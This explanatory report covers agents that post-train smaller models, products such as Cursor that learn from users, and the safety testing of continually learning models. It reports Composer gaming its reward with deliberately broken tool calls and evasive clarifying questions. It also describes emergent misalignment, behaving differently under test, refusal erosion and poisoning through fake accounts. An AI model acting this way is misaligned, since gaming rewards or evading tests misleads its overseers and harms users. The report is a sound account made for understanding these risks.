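- **Training.** It must use one fixed software package, do a small trial run first and update all the weights when fine-tuning.
- **Evaluation.** It runs the benchmark's real evaluation, looks at 15 randomly chosen answers, and classifies each main type of failure as a problem with the data, the training or the prompt format.
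- **Planning and records.** It logs every attempt and sets a concrete criterion for the success of the next one.

With these tools, GPT-5.4 rose from 23.21 to 26.94 in OpenAI's harness and from 19.71 to 23.35 in OpenCode, an open-source one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is weaker at this work, rose from 12.13 to 19.58. The tools consist of human expertise, so these gains measure how much that expertise helped. It accounted for about a fifth of GPT-5.4's total improvement over the untrained models in OpenAI's harness, with the agent achieving the rest on its own, and about three fifths of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

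The gain for GPT-5.4 is not much larger than the variation between experiments. Rank and colleagues measured 20.2 for the same model and harness without the tools, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across runs. The tools also slightly lowered the score on Gemma. The larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more convincing.

Yu and colleagues also removed one group of tools at a time while GPT-5.4 trained Qwen3-4B.

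| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| None (plain command line) | 26.7 |
| All | 32.6 |
| All except data | 29.1 |
| All except evaluation | 24.0 |
| All except planning and records | 24.1 |
| All except training | 20.2 |

Three of the incomplete sets did worse than no tools. The losses add up to 33 points, far more than the 5.9 that the full set gained. The parts therefore depend on one another, and the gain can't be divided neatly among them. For example, without the training tools, the agent stored its models less consistently and its evaluations failed more often.

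Progress was slow even in the full version of this experiment, where the agent submitted a trained model for evaluation 111 times and kept seven improvements. Across all the runs that Yu and colleagues analysed, choosing data that resembled the benchmark was among the most productive steps, leading to an improvement in 8 of 26 cases. Training on pairs of better and worse answers led to an improvement in only 1 of 35.

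Agents tend to stay with the first method they try, and they often change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. *TrainExplorer* addresses both problems. Its agent draws up a list of possible methods from a library built from more than 300 research papers, and each new experiment then changes a single component of an earlier one. The agent switched to a different strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the same model in Claude Code, and its score rose from 31.70 to 39.02. On Qwen3-1.7B, the system scored 37.8 with both features, 34.2 without the one-change rule and 32.5 without the library.

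This library also consists of human knowledge, but people no longer have to turn it into step-by-step rules. Waiting for a better model can improve results more than either kind of help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.23 with a plain command line, over nine points more than GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess.

### Teaching a model to train models

Being bad at training other models is itself a skill gap, and Gao and colleagues tried to close it through training. Their software collected datasets from recent conference papers and an evaluation platform and turned them into 281 practice tasks in which an agent has to improve a small model. Stronger models attempted the tasks using AutoTrainess and extra advice about common mistakes. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on the 324 sessions that avoided those mistakes and produced a measurable improvement.

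The larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 13.08 to 29.95 on PostTrainBench, about level with GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. It completed at least one successful training run in 15 of the 28 combinations before the training and in all 28 afterwards. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 7.72 to 16.46. The larger model did much better when Gao and colleagues used both filters than when they used only one. On a shorter version of the benchmark, which OpenAI introduced in its documentation for GPT-5.6, it scored 53.3 with both filters, 30.7 with only the behaviour filter and 26.1 with only the results filter.

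The new skill was uneven. On the shorter benchmark, the trained agent earned 95% of the available credit for function calling and nothing for AIME. The practice tasks included hard mathematics, but the agent had almost no examples to learn from because the stronger models that taught it rarely made progress on those tasks, and so few of their attempts passed the filters. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the final test was, because none of the filters Gao and colleagues describe removes practice tasks that resemble the seven benchmarks.

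### Repairing a small model from its failures

When a company wants to improve a small model that does a single job, it usually starts from a record of the model's mistakes. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this situation. (Atreja also built ALAS, the system that gathers facts from the web.) In Pioneer Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the planning, and the models being trained have up to 8 billion parameters.

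The agent receives a deployed model and a log of failures marked by a person or another language model. It sorts the errors into types and tests the deployed model on further cases to confirm each weakness. It then assembles a training set in which 40% to 60% of the examples are correct ones, including corrected failures. Another 25% to 35% are near misses, inputs that look similar but need a different answer. For example, a bank's assistant could receive the messages "my card never arrived" and "my card arrived but doesn't work". The rest is replayed old training data.

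After retraining, the agent tests the model both on the failures and on a separate set that the old model answered correctly. It looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} f(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(\pi) \le 2$$

where $\pi$ is a complete recipe of data, settings and training method, $f(\pi)$ is the resulting score, and $r(\pi)$ is the number of previously correct answers that the new model gets wrong. A recipe that fixes fifty errors and breaks three old answers is rejected. PostTrainBench has no such condition.

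Atreja and colleagues report two repairs. On intent classification, which means working out what a user wants, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 99.3%, so the share of errors fell from 15.1% to 0.7%. On finding names and other entities in text, the F1 score rose from 0.345 to 0.810. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of reported entities that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true entities that the model finds:

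$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Both deployments were simulations that used public benchmark tasks and involved no actual customers. A separate test used synthetic logs with increasing noise. The agent improved the model or kept its performance steady in all seven scenarios, while simple retraining lowered performance by as much as 43 points. Real logs may contain problems that the synthetic ones lack, such as users changing their minds about what they asked for.

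The system can also start from only a task description. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, it raised Llama 3.2 3B from 5.3% to 72.6% in six rounds. Most of the gain came from learning the answer format, which alone brought the model to 61.3%. Adding written-out reasoning raised it to 68.6%, and reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 helped it reach 72.6%. Five more rounds each made the model worse, so the agent discarded them.

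All the authors work at Fastino Labs. They keep one component secret, the module that lets the agent work through hundreds of steps without losing track of earlier decisions. Outside researchers would have to build their own version to repeat the results.

### What people still supplied

| Study | Who chose the goal | Who supplied the test | Which model changed | Did gains hold on unseen tasks? |
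|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers, from public benchmarks | A small base model | Not tested beyond the target benchmark |
| Yu and colleagues | The researchers | PostTrainBench | A small base model | Not tested beyond the target benchmark |
| *TrainExplorer* | The researchers | PostTrainBench | A small base model | Not tested beyond the target benchmark |
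| Gao and colleagues | The researchers | Software that adapted published datasets, then PostTrainBench | Two open models, which learned from stronger ones | Partly: skill at training models carried over from the practice tasks to PostTrainBench |
| Atreja and colleagues | The user, through a task description or a failure log | The agent, from public data, or whoever marked the failures | A small specialised model | Checked on held-out cases of the same job |

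Of the six premises, these agents are strongest on getting data and turning it into a skill. They do both without help for tens of dollars, work that would have taken an engineer days. They mostly did not have to notice a gap or decide what counts as a right answer, because the benchmark or the marked log supplied both. Pioneer Agent goes furthest, since it works out for itself what a group of failures has in common.

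The task is also easier than self-repair because the agent is larger than the student. A frontier model training a 4-billion-parameter model can write far better explanations than the student could. Some agents also use a third model's answers as training data. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained its student on a larger model's answers in 10 of the 28 combinations, mostly for health advice and creative writing. The rules permit this, but Gao and colleagues regard it as a relatively simple way to raise a score. A frontier model repairing itself would have no stronger model to copy, so it would depend on exact checks, real environments or its own judgement.

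Gao and colleagues say they have not yet used their trained models to train an improved successor, though they plan to. Cost is one obstacle to doing this with a large model. For the same data, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. An attempt that costs $30 with the models in PostTrainBench would cost about $3,000 with a model 100 times as large, and the agents above often needed many attempts for each improvement they kept.

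## Released systems that learn from use

Companies already sell AI systems that improve as people use them. Some save memories without changing the model's weights. For others, the developer retrains the model on usage data and releases a new version. A third kind would change its weights continuously during use.

As of late November 2026, no frontier model is publicly known to update its weights for each user. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) said that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. It also noted that companies disclose little about when they update a model, so outsiders could miss a change.

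### What changes in current products

When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it is reading saved text. In research published on 6 November 2026, Anthropic had Claude review and correct its notes between sessions, which the company calls dreaming. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a test in the video game Pokémon Red. Claude's notes placed a building on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west, so when Claude left the building, it assumed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and did not reach the city beyond. After comparing its notes with the full log of the session, it corrected the entry and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single example, and Claude's weights did not change, as they would in Patel's version of dreaming.

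GitHub periodically retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in Copilot, its coding assistant. It trains dozens of candidates a month, some to fix problems that developers have reported. GitHub tests each candidate offline, and then its own engineers use it daily. The most promising candidates handle a small percentage of real requests, and GitHub compares how often people accept their suggestions.

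The start-up Trajectory offers model retraining to individual companies. According to Inc. Russia, a client connects Trajectory's platform to its own software and collects data on how well an open model performs, and the platform then retrains the model automatically. One client, Harvey, uses the platform to teach models contract analysis. The founders say people keep control of the process. The article reports no measured gains, so it shows demand for learning from each client's work but not how well that learning succeeds.

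### Prototypes that change their own weights

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a model that alternates between use and offline learning. Google published a post about the method in October. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model first holds new information in fast, temporary memory. During "sleep" it stops taking input, moves some of that information into previously unused weights, and clears the temporary memory. It then generates practice examples by mixing knowledge from different parts of the network, filters them, and trains on those that remain.

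In one test, the model learned to translate into several unfamiliar languages, one after another, and lost almost none of its earlier skill. The experiments used Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users. Google hasn't reported how much computing a sleep cycle takes or announced a product.

The agents in PostTrainBench trained smaller models, but a preprint of 16 November describes a model that changes itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter open model received its own weights, some graded answers to mathematics problems and a Python workspace without training tools. It could test an edit to its weights before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits. The best raised accuracy on 490 new problems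 from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added 4.0 points, and the third added 0.5, which may have been luck.

Every session began from the original weights, so these gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Researchers had supplied the subject and the graded answers. Nobody outside the team is known to have repeated the result.

### How Cursor trains on its users

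The best-documented product that learns from use is Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how those predictions become training data:

1. **Suggest.** The model either shows an edit or stays silent.
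2. **Record the response.** The programmer presses Tab to accept the edit, or rejects it.
3. **Assign a reward.** In a simplified version, an accepted edit earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0.
4. **Update the weights.** Training makes choices with high rewards more likely.
5. **Release the new version.** Users receive it, and their responses supply the next round of data.

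If the programmer would accept an edit with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by showing an edit when $p$ is above 25% and by showing nothing when $p$ is below that. The actual reward also depends on the length of the edit and whether the model can then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

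To improve the average reward $J$, the software estimates its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's choice, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that choice. The average has to be over choices the model makes with its current weights. After an update, the old responses come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect suitable data. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

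The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that is a relative increase and programmers had the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and programmers would again accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but much less than learning to write code it couldn't write before.

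### The coding agent

Cursor later used the method on Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that software can imitate the agent's computer quite accurately, but imitating the person giving the instructions is much harder. Training on real users' responses avoids the errors of a simulated user, which Patel's simulated workplaces would also face.

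In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the weights and runs the new model on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. Cursor releases the new model if nothing important has got worse. A full cycle takes about five hours. The weights stay fixed between releases, so this is very frequent retraining and not quite continuous learning.

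In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report baseline rates or margins of error. The gains in quality look real but small, and the figures come from the company that sells the product.

The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts earned no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It would have kept editing less and less if Cursor had not caught the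 problem through monitoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work isn't done. This holds for faults that users notice, but a security hole might go unnoticed for months, and the edit containing it would meanwhile count as one that had lasted.

Developers still create practice tasks for models that learn from use. Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. When the model began to solve most of the original tasks during training, Cursor created harder ones.

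### One lesson for everyone, or one for each user

Tab's users all teach it nearly the same skill, predicting edits that programmers will accept. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* treats this similarity as necessary for Tab's success, because changing weights takes far more data than one person produces. Patel had seen no released model learn different lessons for different users.

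To see why pooling helps, suppose the ideal update for user $u$ is

$$g_u = g + d_u$$

where $g$ is the lesson that all users share and $d_u$ is the part specific to this user, which averages to zero across users. If one example gives an estimate with a typical random error of $\sigma$, then $n$ examples from one person reduce the error to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $n$ examples from each of $U$ people, the error in $g$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{nU}$, a thousand times smaller for a million users. But the same averaging removes $d_u$, so the pooled update contains nothing about how a particular person works.

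Checking whether an update helped has the same difficulty. Cursor would need roughly 33,000 suggestions from each version to detect reliably that an acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 31%. Its users would produce enough for both versions within a minute, even if only a third of requests led to a suggestion. A programmer who saw 200 suggestions a day would need about eleven months to see as many.

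A company with 1,000 such programmers could supply the data in eight hours. This makes organisations a more promising target than individuals, and Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Data would accumulate much more slowly in work with fewer and slower results. A law firm might close a few hundred similar contracts in a year, and each client's reaction could have many causes.

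### Cost, privacy and poisoning

Storing separate weights for each user would be affordable if each had only a small LoRA. At an assumed 100 megabytes each, a million LoRAs would take 100 terabytes, while a million full copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take 140,000 terabytes. Running separate versions is harder than storing them, because requests to different versions can't share one set of weights. A LoRA may also be too small a change to close the gaps that matter most.

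Every version also needs testing. A company can put one shared model through GitHub's three stages, but a model that serves one person doesn't have enough users to compare two versions. Automatic tests could catch general damage. They wouldn't show whether the model had learned the right lesson about that person's work unless someone wrote tests for that too.

Confidential data is another obstacle. A shared model trained on a bank's internal code might reproduce some of it for a competitor. Separate weights for each organisation would prevent this, although an employee could still see something meant for a different department. Data is also harder to remove from weights than from saved notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a user can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. In a design like Google's,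 a correction would be easy until the next sleep phase and much harder afterwards.

When a model learns from strangers, attackers can train it too. Pooling users' data protects against this only on topics that many honest users work on. A thousand fake accounts would hardly affect what a model with a million users learns about a popular programming language, but if only 200 real users worked with some obscure library, the same accounts could teach the model to recommend an unsafe version of it. Giving each customer separate weights limits the damage to one customer, but an agent that learns from web pages or emails could still learn from text that an attacker planted there.

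Customers may dislike even harmless changes. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at the company, says fixed weights help build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A hospital that had checked a model for its own purposes would have to check it again after each update.

### What a safety test still covers

A safety test covers only the weights that testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if a model keeps learning after testers examine $M$, users encounter $M'$ and then $M''$, so the test report no longer describes the system they are using.

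The argument uses an imaginary coding assistant that updates itself whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. It might learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers and become better at attacks. Training for user satisfaction could gradually make it refuse less, because many people who push back against a refusal have a legitimate reason. It could also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. Ordinary forgetting could weaken its refusals too, and none of these changes requires an attacker.

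These scenarios are hypothetical. Composer's clarifying questions make the general mechanism more believable, since a reward based on users' behaviour did produce a change that nobody wanted. Cursor's cycle shows that a developer can test a model between updates, at least for coding ability. Outside testers would struggle to keep up, because with a release every five hours, a weekly test would examine about one version in 34.

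The Initiative also warns that a model under constant testing could learn from the tests. Testers could largely avoid this by using a copy and discarding its updates, but they would then measure only the model's current abilities, not what it is likely to learn next.

This matters most when a model narrowly fails a test for dangerous abilities. Suppose a harmful task has five independent steps, and a model succeeds at each of four steps 95% of the time but at the fifth only 2% of the time. It completes the whole task in 1.6% of attempts ($0.95^4 \times 0.02$). If practice raised its success rate on the weak step to 90%, the model would complete the task in 73% of attempts. The original score is low because of a single weak step, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

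The failure is less reassuring if the model could easily repair it. A model could practise breaking into computer systems on copies of real software, because success can be detected automatically. Many steps in laboratory biology are harder to practise because they need materials, time and a skilled person to judge the result. Testers could report scores for each step, then fine-tune a copy of the model on the weakest one to see how quickly it improves. For a system that learns, this would be more informative than testing the original weights again.

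### Harmful side effects of training

An update can also cause harm unrelated to the skill it was meant to improve. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. In conversations that weren't about code, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for equally insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

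Researchers chose that data because it was bad, so a model practising on sound code shouldn't have the same problem. But a model that trains on its own successful attempts could learn from some that succeeded by cheating, and a coding test afterwards might show only an improvement.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) looked for harm in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or way of organising work, and found problems with all four, even in agents built on leading models. Some agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security flaws when they created or reused tools. A customer-service agent could learn from its records that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who hadn't asked. A test can therefore become invalid even if the model's weights stay fixed, so testers also need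 to examine the model with the notes and tools it has gathered.

### Proposed remedies

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has proposed limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and retesting it whenever it passes the limit. An obvious measure of drift is the KL divergence between the two versions' answers, which also predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*. But an average over ordinary use could miss a large change in how the model handles dangerous requests. If a model refused 99% of dangerous requests when tested and now refuses 1%, the divergence on those requests, counting only whether it refuses, is about 4.5. If one request in a million is dangerous, this adds only 0.0000045 to the average, so developers would have to measure drift on dangerous requests separately.

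The Initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned, and separating the parts that keep learning from stable parts that hold safety behaviour. Logs would help trace the cause of an accident. Separation is less certain to work, because a LoRA can change a model's answers completely while the original weights stay fixed, but it would still let a developer switch off the new learning.

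Another proposal is to check the network's internal structure after every update. If researchers knew which features made a model refuse requests, software could check whether those features were still present, perhaps before any change showed up in the model's answers. This would need new research, because current methods for studying a network's internals mostly describe one fixed version of it.

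The researchers whose model edited its own weights call for a person to approve each version it produces. That is practical for a few edits a day. If every user had a separate model, approval would have to depend on automatic tests, and people could closely review only the versions those tests flagged.
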